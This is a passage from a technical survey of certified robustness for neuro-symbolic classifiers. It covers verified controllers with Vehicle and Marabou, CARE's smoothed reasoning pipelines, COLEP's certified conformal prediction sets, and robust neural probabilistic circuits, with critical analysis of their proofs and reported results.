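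The property can cover all possible inputs, whereas a robustness certificate covers only inputs near one image. Checking all possible inputs often produces counterexamples that are random noise, so Xie and colleagues use another network, an autoencoder, to restrict the check to inputs that resemble the training data. An autoencoder learns to reproduce familiar images, so a large error in its copy indicates that the image is unfamiliar. With this restriction, the counterexamples for handwritten digits looked much more like digits.

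Their 2022 experiments used small networks, with 5 to 35 neurons per hidden layer, and road-sign images reduced to 256 input values. One property required the main network to recognise a class whenever the specification network did. The tool proved this property for every network on road signs, but on handwritten digits it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time.

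Xie and colleagues attribute the road-sign result to the low resolution. It is still surprising that two separately trained networks agree on every possible input, including noise. This could be because some specification networks never detected their class, which would make the property hold trivially. The proof's value also depends on the accuracy of the specification network. If both networks miss the same stop sign, the property still holds even though the car does not stop.

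Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, deal with conventional programs that call a network. They divide the proof into three parts:

- The program is safe if the component it calls satisfies some condition, stated in ordinary units such as metres.
- A network that satisfies a corresponding condition on its raw numerical inputs and outputs will satisfy the condition in metres.
- The trained network does satisfy the numerical condition.

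The user writes the condition once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for Marabou, and a statement in Agda, a language for proofs that a computer can check. This is meant to close what Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap, the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the program with proofs about the network.

Their demonstration is a car on a straight road six units wide in a changing crosswind. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The Agda proof shows that this follows if the controller's output, plus twice the current sensor reading, minus the previous reading, stays between −1.25 and 1.25 for all readings up to 3.25 from the centre, which is half the road's width plus the sensor error. Marabou proves that the network meets this condition.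 The result covers a journey of any length, which a certificate for a single image cannot do.

Vehicle accepts only linear constraints, because those are what Marabou can solve. It can handle the driving rules if each output is first reduced to yes or no, as in "if the red-light output is above one half, so is the braking output". It cannot handle the probability that the rules hold, because computing that probability multiplies outputs together. The two versions can give different results. With b = 0.1 and c = r = 0.4, the yes-or-no version is satisfied, since the outputs indicate a clear road and the car accelerates, but the probability that the rules hold is only 0.42. Daggitt and colleagues add that their approach is hard to apply to computer vision, where nobody can write a precise definition of the right answer.

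| Work | Symbolic part | Inputs the proof covers | Probabilistic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manginas and colleagues | rules compiled into a circuit | small changes to one image | yes |
| Xie and colleagues | logical conditions on several networks | all inputs that meet a condition | no |
| Daggitt and colleagues | a program that calls a network | every situation in a model of the environment | no |

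All these proofs depend on the verifier having no errors. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, points out that even exact solvers have bugs and rounding errors, which an attacker could exploit. Verifying a whole solver is close to infeasible, but the solver can instead produce a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check.

This already works for Marabou. The solver can prove that a set of linear inequalities has no solution by giving multipliers that combine them into a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1, and a checker only has to do the sum. Desmartin and colleagues built such a checker and proved it correct, using exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors. Komendantskaya notes that solvers with probabilistic guarantees still lack anything comparable. An IBP certificate for a circuit should be fairly easy to check, since repeating the calculation in exact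 arithmetic takes a single pass. But the checker would also have to confirm that the circuit represents the intended rules.

### Tighter bounds and certified training

As next steps, Manginas and colleagues name tighter relaxations and certified training, which trains a network so that its bounds are easy to prove. As of December 2026, no published work is known to have done either through a rule circuit, although most of the necessary tools exist.

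A designer who wants tighter bounds could start with auto_LiRPA, the software Manginas and colleagues already use. *Veriphi* (2026) describes it as the reference implementation of the methods behind α,β-CROWN, a leading entry in the international verification competitions. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient descent, as the tightest of the methods that do not split the problem into cases. The same adjustment could also help to choose between the alternative bounds for a product in a circuit.

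Certified training would probably make the larger difference on ROAD-R, as it did for Melis and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The circuit would not prevent such training, because it is as easy to differentiate as any other layer.

A network trained on the rules alone could satisfy them by always braking. The training objective would therefore also need certified bounds on the labelled outputs, so that the detector still has to find the red light.

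Some sets of rules are also too large to compile into a circuit, although Marra and colleagues reject the general claim that symbolic methods cannot scale. *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* addresses this problem for training by compiling the rules only partially, into one circuit that never exceeds the true count and another that never falls below it. The same two circuits could support a certificate by giving the verifier its lower and upper limits. The certificate would be valid however early the compiler stopped, but stopping early would leave a wide gap between the limits.

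## Approximate reasoning, smoothing the whole pipeline, and certified prediction sets

The multiplier bound and the rule circuit both require limits on the reasoning layer. Smoothing the sensors and rules together as one function avoids these limits. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this, and also replaces exact MLN inference with a trained network so that the pipeline can use more than a thousand rules. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) keeps separate sensor intervals but changes the guarantee. Its pipeline outputs a set of possible answers, and the certificate concerns how often that set contains the correct one.

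### A graph network in place of exact inference

CARE's largest pipeline classifies photographs from AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal. A main sensor names the animal, and other sensors report 85 attributes, such as "furry", and 28 groups, such as "big cat". The pipeline therefore has 163 statements, connected by 1,590 rules such as "panda ⇒ furry". Listing every possible world would take about 10⁴⁹ entries.

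Zhang and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the MLN. The statements are independent in their family, except that the probabilities of the 50 animals must sum to one, so 163 numbers specify each distribution. A graph convolutional network (GCN) computes these numbers from the sensors' outputs. It has a node for each statement and an edge between statements that share a rule, and each node updates its value using its neighbours' values. The running time grows with the number of edges, not the number of worlds.

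Training alternates between two steps:

- In the E-step, the rule weights stay fixed and the GCN learns to match the MLN. The program samples worlds from the GCN's probabilities and rewards those that satisfy heavily weighted rules. The partition function is constant here, so it drops out.
- In the M-step, the GCN stays fixed and the rule weights change to make the sampled worlds more probable. The partition function now depends on the weights, so Zhang and colleagues replace the probability of a whole world with a product of simpler terms, each statement's probability given all the others.

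The E-step also trains the GCN to predict the correct labels. This improves accuracy, but it moves the GCN's outputs away from the MLN's wherever the rules and the labels disagree. Zhang and colleagues do not report how close the GCN's outputs are to those of exact inference.

The independence assumption causes errors of its own. Suppose a rule of weight 3 requires two statements to be equal, and the sensors give each a probability of 1/2. The exact probability of each statement is then 0.50. An independent distribution cannot represent that the statements tend to be true or false together, and the two closest independent distributions give both statements a probability of 0.93 or both a probability of 0.07. The approximation can therefore turn an undecided case into a confident answer.

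### Certifying the vote of the whole pipeline

To certify an image, the program runs all the sensors and the GCN on each noisy copy and counts how often each class wins. If the winner's share of the votes is at least p after allowing for sampling error, the answer is stable within a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The smoothing theorem holds for any function, so the proof requires no limits on the sensors or the reasoning layer.

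The certificate covers the vote of the GCN pipeline, not the exact MLN. If the GCN represents the rules badly, the certificate is still valid, but the certified answer may break the rules.

Smoothing the whole pipeline can also certify a larger radius than separate intervals do. Suppose several sensors detect equivalent features of a stop sign, and two-way rules make the reasoning layer follow the majority. Assume also that, with σ = 0.5, each sensor is confidently correct on 90% of the noisy copies and confidently wrong on the rest, and that the sensors' errors are independent. The table shows the largest certifiable radius, ignoring sampling error.

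| Number of sensors | Separate intervals | Whole pipeline smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 1.19 |

With separate intervals, every sensor's lower limit reaches one half at a radius of 0.64, and as shown earlier, no number of such sensors can then support a certificate. When the engineer smooths the whole pipeline, the majority vote of three sensors corrects most individual errors and is right on 97.2% of the copies.

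The rules therefore only need to correct errors caused by random noise, so no helper sensor has to withstand the worst perturbation. But the gain depends on the sensors failing on different noisy copies. If all three failed on the same copies, the majority would be right on only 90% of all copies and the radius would return to 0.64.

This approach also needs only one confidence limit per image, so the allowed failure probability does not have to be divided among the sensors. However, the reasoning layer must run on every noisy copy. For AwA2, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 copies with one main network and 85 attribute networks, which requires at least 860,000 network passes per photograph. Computing a separate smoothed interval for each sensor takes the same number of network passes but far fewer runs of the reasoning layer.

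A small pipeline can combine whole-pipeline smoothing with exact inference. At one millisecond per inference, 10,000 copies take ten seconds. If the designer later changes a rule, only the reasoning layer has to run again, using the stored sensor outputs.

### CARE on animals, words, road signs and malware

Zhang and colleagues compared CARE with five kinds of smoothed model that use no rules. Three are single classifiers. One was trained in the ordinary way on noisy images, one with adversarial training, and one with the consistency training described earlier. The other two are SWEEN, a weighted ensemble of six networks, and MultiTask, one network that learns the attribute labels along with the classes.

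The next table shows the best certified accuracy at each radius, across all noise levels. For malware, the radius is the number of yes-or-no features of a PDF file that an attacker may change.

| Dataset | Radius | Best method without rules (2022) | CARE (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 0 | 84.2% | 96.6% |
| AwA2 | 1.0 | 56.8% | 78.2% |
| AwA2 | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Word50, whole words | 0 | 59.0% | 97.2% |
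| Word50, whole words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Word50, whole words | 1.0 | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| Road signs | 0.2 | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Road signs | 0.5 | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| Road signs | 1.0 | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| PDF malware | 4 features | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| PDF malware | 7 features | 53.8% | 54.5% |

The gains on animals and words are large and appear even without a perturbation. At σ = 1.0 on AwA2, the ordinary classifier gets 59.6% of the images right, while CARE with the same kind of main sensor gets 87.0%. The pipeline has a larger certified radius because it is much better at recognising very noisy photographs.

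On Word50, CARE has to choose among all fifty words, while the pipeline of Yang and colleagues chose among ten. CARE's rules are also more useful because 800 of them, of the form "d in position 1, a in position 4 and m in position 5 ⇒ dream", can raise a word's probability. The rules printed in the earlier paper could only lower it.

On road signs, CARE beats the best alternative by at most 1.4 percentage points, or seven of the 486 test images. Yang and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.2 points over a single classifier at their smallest bound. At a radius of 0.1, CARE beats the ordinary classifier by 2.7 points but the consistency-trained one by only 0.4, so training a single network better can provide most of the improvement.

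CARE's results also stay within the sampling limit, unlike some that Yang and colleagues reported. With σ = 0.12, every method, including CARE, scores zero on road signs at a radius of 0.50.

All these baselines predate the stronger diffusion-based smoothing described earlier. An up-to-date comparison on AwA2 would put a diffusion model in front of both the single classifier and CARE's sensors.

### How much of CARE's gain comes from the rules

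CARE uses more networks and more labels than a single classifier, and adds a trained GCN and the rules. Zhang and colleagues ran several comparisons that separate the effects of some of these differences.

Adding more networks alone improves certified accuracy only slightly. On AwA2 with σ = 0.5, enlarging the SWEEN ensemble from 3 to 30 networks raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 46.4% to 48.2%, while CARE with an ordinary main sensor reached 66.4%.

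Extra labels can matter more than rules. For malware, Zhang and colleagues highlight a rise from 22.6% to 54.5% at seven changed features, but the 22.6% is SWEEN's result. MultiTask, which uses the same extra labels as CARE but no rules, reached 53.8%, so everything else in CARE, including the rules, accounts for less than one point of the gain.

Another test on AwA2 kept the sensors but replaced the GCN with a linear classifier. At σ = 1.0 and a radius of 2.0, certified accuracy fell to about 36%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning component is necessary, but the linear classifier is a weak baseline. Without a perturbation, it classified 51.6% of the images correctly, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary classifier, although it could have matched a main sensor of that kind by ignoring the other sensors.

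The results for this linear classifier are also identical to those for MultiTask on AwA2 at all three noise levels. Two different models are unlikely to match exactly, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. AwA2 may therefore have only one valid comparison that uses the attribute labels without rules.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of knowledge sensors, with an ordinary main sensor and σ = 1.0.

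| Knowledge sensors | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 67.6% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| 30 | 76.8% | 61.0% | 40.8% |
| 50 | 81.8% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| 70 | 86.0% | 76.4% | 57.8% |
| all | 87.0% | 78.2% | 61.0% |

Accuracy rises steadily as sensors are added, but each one brings a network, a set of labels and several rules at once. Ten knowledge sensors do not beat the baselines at every radius, although Zhang and colleagues write that ten are enough. At radius 2.0, ten sensors certify 29.2%, compared with 36.0% for the consistency-trained single classifier.

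None of these tests isolates the effect of the rules' content. The GCN learns from class labels, so it could learn to associate pandas with fur without being given that rule. A direct test would keep the sensors and the GCN but connect each animal to the wrong attributes, or remove the edges. Zhang and colleagues report neither test. Their results show that combining many attribute sensors with a trained network can greatly increase certified accuracy, but not how much of the increase depends on the rules.

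In an experiment with actual attacks on Word50, with σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of size 1.2, CARE kept 63.2% of its answers correct when the attack targeted only the word network. This fell to 46.2% at best when the attack also targeted the helpers, the letter networks. The certificate, which covers every attack, holds for 18.0%.

### Conformal prediction

A classifier that must give one answer has no certificate when two answers remain plausible. Conformal prediction lets it return both. The user chooses a coverage level, such as 90%, and the method returns a set of labels that contains the correct one for at least that share of new images.

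The method needs labeled calibration images that were not used in training. For each image, it computes a score that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, but the sets will then be large. An attack breaks the symmetry because the attacker changes the new image but not the calibration images.

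### Passing sensor intervals through COLEP's circuits

COLEP first corrects each class probability with rules. Its circuits compute the same distribution as an MLN, but Kang and colleagues divide the rules among the circuits by type. For road signs, they use one circuit each for shape, border colour and content, with 28 rules in all. Within a circuit, each statement appears only on the left of implications or only on the right. The corrected probability is a weighted average of the circuits' outputs, with more weight for more accurate circuits.

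Averaging loses some of the evidence that a joint model would combine. In the running example's worst case, the octagon rule alone gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.28 and the word rule alone gives 0.75. Their equally weighted average is 0.51, while the joint model gives 0.73.

The rules in the experiments are also fairly weak. Kang and colleagues describe an attack that makes the stop-sign sensor output 0.9 for a speed-limit sign while the octagon sensor correctly outputs 0. A rule of weight w lowers the stop-sign probability to 0.9/(0.1·e^w + 0.9), which is 0.67 at their weight of 1.5. The weight would have to exceed 2.2 to bring the probability below one half.

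Kang and colleagues obtain intervals after reasoning by smoothing each sensor separately and using the direction of the rules. Raising a sensor's output can only reduce the total weight of the worlds that satisfy the rules if its statement appears only on the left side of rules, and can only increase that weight if the statement appears only on the right. Applying this to the worlds with and without the class in question gives a formula for the limits and avoids a search over corners.

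The formula is valid but can be loose, because it lets one sensor take different values in the two totals. Consider the rules "no vehicles ⇒ circle" and "do not enter ⇒ circle", both with weight 1.5. The "no vehicles" sensor has a lower limit of 0.6, the "do not enter" sensor lies between 0.05 and 0.5, and the circle sensor lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The formula gives "no vehicles" a guaranteed probability of 0.496. The exact worst case is 0.511, which occurs when every sensor is at its lower limit. Since the circuits contain only implications without negation, the earlier result about such rules gives exact limits with no extra computation.

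Kang and colleagues report that the rules add less than half a millisecond to a forward pass. They cannot have measured this on the circuit they describe, which has a separate node for every possible world and would need about 10¹⁵ nodes for 50 animal classes alone. A smaller circuit is possible because rules that share no statements can be evaluated separately.

### Guaranteed coverage under attack

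COLEP offers two guarantees. One keeps the 90% target and enlarges the prediction sets. For this guarantee, COLEP calibrates on the worst score that each calibration image could receive under any allowed perturbation. A clean test image comes from the same source as the calibration images, and its worst-case score is at least as high as the score it actually receives under an allowed attack. If the worst-case score is below the threshold, the attacked image's score must be too.

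The other guarantee leaves the sets unchanged and bounds how far coverage could fall. Suppose the ordinary threshold lies above about 900 of the ordinary scores for 1,000 calibration images, but above only 780 of their worst-case scores. The guaranteed coverage is then about 78%.

The proof of both guarantees has a gap. COLEP calibrates a separate yes-or-no question for each class, such as "is this a stop sign?", on all the images. Kang and colleagues take the largest miss rate of any one question as a limit on how often the prediction set misses the correct class. But these misses can add up across classes. Suppose there are twelve equally common classes and every corrected probability is 0.01 for every image. The prediction set is then always empty, even though each question still reaches 90% coverage because "no" is the right answer for eleven images in twelve.

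A designer can fix this by calibrating each class's threshold only on images of that class. The allowance for sampling error also needs to change, because it covers the failure of only one sensor's interval. A corrected probability depends on several sensors' intervals, so the union bound should apply across all of them.

### When reasoning improves coverage

Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when their pipeline covers the correct answer more often than its main network alone. It requires that

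- the main network is right on more than half of clean images and fewer than half of attacked ones, for every class
- on average, reasoning raises the probability of a class when it is correct and lowers it when it is not.

Let n_c and n_a be the numbers of clean calibration images and attacked test images, A_c and A_a the main network's accuracies on them, and d the average size of the correction. If d is the same in every case, COLEP has the higher coverage with a probability of at least

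1 − exp(−2n_a(½ − A_a)²d²) − n_c · exp(−2n_c(A_c − ½)²d²).

This can require a large correction. With the 973 calibration images of the road-sign experiment, a clean accuracy of 95% and d = 0.1, the last term is about 19, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With d = 0.2, the term is about 0.0001.

The condition on the correction also excludes many natural rules. The example rules Kang and colleagues give for their experiments put the class on the left, as in "stop sign ⇒ octagon". As explained earlier, such rules can only lower a class's probability, so they fail the condition. Rules like "the word 'STOP' ⇒ stop sign" can meet it, but a gain follows from the analysis only if the product of the linked sensors' confidences is high enough. At a rule weight of 1.5, the product must exceed 0.56, so two sensors at 0.8 are confident enough (0.64), but three at 0.8 are not (0.51).

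One-way rules may still help a conformal method, because the method recalibrates its threshold after the correction. If the rules lower the correct class from 0.90 to 0.85 and a wrong class from 0.60 to 0.20, a new threshold can keep the correct class and drop the wrong one, which makes the prediction set smaller. The theorem does not address set size. It also compares coverage on attacked images, so it does not show that the rules raise the certified lower limit.

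### COLEP's measurements

The main baseline, RSCP by Gendler and colleagues, smooths the scores of a single network. Kang and colleagues set a coverage target of 90% and attacked both methods with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, using perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.25.

| Dataset | Rules | RSCP coverage (2024) | RSCP average set size | COLEP coverage (2024) | COLEP average set size |
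|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, 12 classes | 28 | 96.8% | 2.36 | 97.0% | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 30 | 91.0% | 3.56 | 92.3% | 2.55 |
| AwA2, 50 classes | 187 | 92.3% | 5.98 | 95.2% | 4.57 |

Both methods stayed above the target, so the gap in the proof did no visible harm here. COLEP's sets were 10% smaller on road signs, 28% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 24% smaller on AwA2. The road-sign figures are identical to four digits under a different, single attack, which suggests that one set of results may have been reused.

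Kang and colleagues also plotted certified coverage at radii of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.50. COLEP had higher certified coverage than RSCP on all three datasets, by a large margin at 0.50. Kang and colleagues kept the radius at half the certification noise, so a sensor with a smoothed output of 0.90 has a lower limit of 0.78 at every radius. Larger radii reduce certified coverage only because the images are noisier. The curves also depend on the incomplete proof.

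As with CARE, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules, because COLEP also has additional networks and labels, and it bounds probabilities whereas RSCP bounds scores. When each rule type was tested alone, colour rules helped most on road signs, and rules about where an object is found, such as in the sky or in water, helped most on CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues attribute this to how accurately the sensors detect these features. Using all the rules together gave the highest certified coverage.

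### One stable answer or a set that contains the truth

| | Certified answer (CARE) | Certified set (COLEP) |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | one particular image | the average over many images |
| What cannot happen under attack | the answer changes | coverage falls below the stated level |
| What it requires of the data | nothing | calibration images from the same source as the clean test images |
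| Effect of unreliable sensors | fewer images have a certificate | the sets grow |
| Remaining error | a stable answer may be wrong | some sets miss the truth |

Coverage and certified accuracy percentages are not comparable. A prediction set that lists all twelve road signs has 100% coverage but is useless, so coverage means little without the set size. Certified accuracy can't be raised by listing more signs, because each image gets only one answer.

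The choice depends on what the system does next. A car that receives the set "stop sign or yield sign" can slow down in either case, even though neither label is individually certified. But a set with only one label does not certify that label, because an attack may have removed the correct one. A 90% guarantee allows this for one image in ten and does not identify which images are affected.

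## Averaging over attributes and building in redundancy

A Markov logic network lowers the weight of possible worlds that break a rule and then rescales the rest. A neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), introduced in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), instead averages over all combinations of attributes. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), Chen and Zhao proved that this averaging limits how far an attack on the sensors can move the answer. They also built a version of the NPC that uses redundancy among the attributes.

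### How averaging limits the damage

An NPC's sensors are attribute networks. Each one outputs a probability for every value of one attribute, such as the colours red, blue and white. Multiplying these outputs gives a probability for each combination, such as "red, circle, slash". The reasoning layer is a probabilistic circuit, which a training algorithm learns from labelled examples, so no expert has to write rules. It supplies the probability of each class given each combination. The output is

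P(class | image) = Σ P(combination | image) · P(class | combination),

where the sum covers all combinations. Only the first factor depends on the image, so an attacker who alters the image cannot change the second.

Chen and Zhao measure changes by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Their theorem is that the class distribution never changes more than the distribution over attribute combinations does.

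To see why, suppose an attack moves 0.1 of probability from some combinations to others. The class distribution changes most if the circuit assigns all the old combinations to one class with certainty and all the new ones to another, and even then only 0.1 of probability changes class. If the circuit is less certain, or if some old and new combinations favour the same class, part of the change cancels.

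The theorem also bounds the change in the distribution over attribute combinations by the sum of the changes in the individual attributes' distributions. Chen and Zhao state this bound as an average over images, but their proof works for each image separately, so it can serve as a certificate. If the sensor intervals let each of three attribute networks' distributions change by at most 0.05, no class probability can change by more than 0.15. Computing this bound requires no search over corners. The formula also has no division, so it avoids the loosening that occurs in interval bound propagation when a pipeline divides one count by another.

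### Averaging against multiplying

An MLN has no such limit. Suppose a hard rule makes each of ten statements true exactly when the answer is "yes", and every sensor outputs 0.5. The probability of "yes" is then 0.5. If an attack raises each output to 0.6, the odds of "yes" become (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58, and its probability rises to 0.98. The output has moved by 0.48, nearly twice as far as the joint distribution of the ten statements, which has moved by about 0.26.

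The amplification comes from the rescaling. Only two of the 1,024 combinations, all true and all false, satisfy the rule, and together they have 0.2% of the probability before the attack and 0.6% after it. The MLN gives the other combinations no weight, so a small change in the joint distribution determines the answer.

The output of an NPC whose circuit follows the majority of the ten statements, with ties split equally, would move from 0.50 to 0.73. This change of 0.23 is within the limit of 0.26, but more than twice the change in any one sensor. The theorem compares the change in the output with the changes in all the attributes together, and many small changes can add up.

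Amplification also helps the defender when the sensors are robust. The next table compares the two methods on the stop-sign example, with hard two-way rules for the MLN and a majority vote for the NPC.

| Worst-case sensor outputs | Multiplying (MLN) | Averaging (NPC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

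Both good and bad evidence affect averaging less than they affect the other method. In this symmetric example, neither method can certify a stop sign when all three intervals include one half, which is the same limit as before.

Chen and Zhao conclude that the circuit does not reduce robustness, which is true in the sense that it adds no change of its own. But if an attack completely changes one attribute, the distribution over combinations can shift by almost 1, and the theorem then allows the class to change completely too.

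### Classes as codewords

The robust version, RNPC, uses the same networks and the same circuit but combines them differently. It starts from a list of the attribute combinations that are common in the data and assigns each to its most probable class. The designer then finds d, the smallest number of attributes in which a listed combination of one class differs from a listed combination of another. From this comes the radius

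r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. RNPC credits each class with the probability of its listed combinations and of all unlisted ones that differ from them in at most r attributes. It weights these totals by the circuit's class probabilities for the listed combinations, then rescales the result to sum to one.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. A sender transmits one of a few agreed strings, called codewords, and the receiver replaces a damaged string with the nearest codeword. If every two codewords differ in at least d positions, the receiver can correct any number of errors below d/2, because the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other codeword. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, applied this to classification by giving each class a codeword and training one classifier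 per position. In their example with d = 7, the predicted class is still correct when any three classifiers are wrong.

Chen and Zhao illustrate their idea with a no-entry sign whose attributes are red, circle and slash. Suppose the only alternative is a sign that is blue, square and has an arrow, so d = 3 and r = 1. On the clean photograph, each network gives the correct value a probability of 0.95. An attack then lowers the probability of "red" to 0.10 and leaves the other two networks' outputs unchanged. The combination "blue, circle, slash", which matches neither sign, now has a probability of 0.81.

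- NPC relies on whatever the circuit learned about combinations it never saw. If the circuit gives "no entry" a probability of 0.5 on all of them, the output is 0.54. If it gives 0.2, the output is 0.27.
- RNPC credits "no entry" with every combination that has at least two of its three attributes, and the output is 0.91.

Correction is impossible when d is 1 or 2, because r is then zero. Dietterich and Bakiri observed that codes whose positions are meaningful to people tend to have very small distances, and in their example two classes differ in a single position. Chen and Zhao report that d = 1 for the full German road-sign dataset when signs are described by colour, shape, symbol and text. Two speed-limit signs may differ only in the printed number, so no other attribute can reveal that an attack has changed it.

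### What the published bounds establish

To compare the two designs, Chen and Zhao assume that the attribute networks satisfy differential privacy, a condition from research on data protection. In this setting it means that the networks are randomised, and that no allowed perturbation changes the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε. With K attributes, the probability of a combination can then change by a factor of at most e^(Kε). Writing α = e^(Kε) − 1, they prove that

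- the movement of NPC's attribute distribution, which limits its output, is at most α/2 times the number of attribute combinations
- RNPC's output moves by at most α.

Five digits have 100,000 combinations, so NPC's bound is 50,000 times as large as RNPC's. Chen and Zhao present this exponential gap as evidence that RNPC is more robust.

The gap comes from a loose step in the proof. Under their assumption, the probability P of a combination can change by at most α·P. The proof replaces this limit with α for every combination, however improbable, and then sums α over 100,000 combinations. Keeping the factor P makes the sum α, because the probabilities add up to one. NPC's bound then becomes α/2, which is smaller than RNPC's. Chen and Zhao also describe a case in which both their bounds are exact, but the changes in that case violate the privacy assumption.

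With ε = 0.1 and five attributes, α is 0.65. The published bound on total variation distance for NPC is about 32,000, although that distance cannot exceed 1. The corrected bound is 0.32. A sharper calculation gives NPC and RNPC the same bound, (e^(Kε) − 1)/(e^(Kε) + 1), which is 0.24 here. Differential privacy therefore gives no reason to prefer RNPC. The differential privacy assumption makes every attribute equally stable, whereas RNPC's advantage is that it still works when a few attributes are lost completely.

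A lemma in the same paper describes that advantage better. It bounds the change in RNPC's output by the largest relative change in the probability credited to any class. If an attack only moves probability among combinations credited to the same class, the output does not change. But in ordinary cases the bound is too loose to serve as a certificate, because a rival class usually starts with almost no probability. In the no-entry example, the attack raises the rival's credit from 0.007 to 0.088. The output changes by 0.08, but the relative change gives a bound of 11.

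### The cost on clean images

RNPC loses some detail because it tolerates errors. If a rare sign really is blue, round and slashed, RNPC treats it as a damaged no-entry sign. Chen and Zhao bound the effect of this lost detail by comparing the true class distribution for an image with the average distribution for each class's listed combinations, and taking the largest difference. When the attributes determine the class, the largest difference comes from a wrong class and is 1, so the bound does not limit the effect.

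The measured cost was negligible on the four datasets they built.

| Dataset | Attributes | d | r | NPC, clean accuracy | RNPC, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | 3 | 3 | 1 | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| Sum of five digits | 5 | 5 | 2 | 99.40% | 99.51% |
| Synthetic faces | 8 | 4 | 1 | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Grouped road signs | 4 | 3 | 1 | 99.57% | 99.49% |

These datasets hide most of the drawback because Chen and Zhao restricted them to combinations that are far apart. The five-digit set uses only ten of the 100,000 possible strings, and no two share a digit in any position, so one correctly read digit identifies the whole string and its sum. In the unrestricted addition task described earlier, d is 1.

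For road signs, merging 29 types of sign into four groups raised d from 1 to 3. One group contains eight speed limits, from 20 to 120. The redundancy comes from no longer distinguishing signs within a group, so an attack that turns a limit of 30 into 80 would not count as an error.

### What the attacks found

Chen and Zhao attacked the attribute networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases a network's error. In the main tests, each attack targeted one attribute. The largest perturbation on digits and road signs changed each pixel by up to 0.11, or about 28 of 255 intensity levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that size, the accuracy of the attacked digit's network fell to almost zero.

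On five-digit sums, NPC's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. Under attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 11, NPC's accuracy fell below 60%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. On synthetic faces, the two designs performed almost identically, and both were robust. Both also beat two other concept bottleneck models, which predict attributes a person can understand and then derive the class from them.

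RNPC's advantage was largest when the number of attacked attributes did not exceed the radius, and tended to shrink when it did. RNPC beat the best alternative by up to 45 percentage points on three-digit sums with one digit attacked, and by 37 points on five-digit sums with two attacked.

On the five-digit task, RNPC was most accurate under attack at the intended value, r = 2. With r = 0, it corrects no errors. It keeps only the ten listed strings and rescales their probabilities, much as an MLN with hard rules would. Its accuracy was still well above that of the alternatives, which were all below 40%. Part of RNPC's gain therefore comes from multiplying evidence and discarding impossible combinations, an operation that NPC's averaging avoids.

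With r = 5, every class receives credit for every combination, so the image no longer affects the output. Accuracy was 29.9% with and without an attack. Three of the ten strings add up to 26, so a system that always answers "26" would be right about 30% of the time.

All these figures come from particular attacks and are not certificates. The attacks aimed to corrupt chosen attributes, not the final answer. An attacker who targeted RNPC's output directly might do better by looking for a perturbation that does just enough damage to three digits at once.

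### Attacks that spread between attributes

Redundancy protects the answer only if the attributes fail separately. On the grouped road signs, RNPC did no better than NPC. Both beat the other models under small perturbations, but their lead faded as the perturbations grew. Chen and Zhao checked the individual networks and found that an attack on any one attribute also sharply reduced the accuracy of the others, and with r = 1 the redundancy can't make up for two wrong attributes.

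They attribute this to correlations in the training images, like the one between "octagon" and "stop sign" described earlier. Diamond-shaped signs in the dataset are always white, so an attack on the shape can also change the output of a colour network that relies on shape.

The five-digit results suggest the same problem. With r = 2, RNPC should tolerate the complete loss of one digit and stay near 99% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to just above 80%, so the attack often damaged at least two other digits. The restricted dataset may be the cause. Since each digit identifies the whole string, the network for the first digit can do well in training by using the second. Widely separated codewords thus create the correlations that let an attack spread. Giving each network only its own part of the image would prevent this for digits, but not for signs, whose colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

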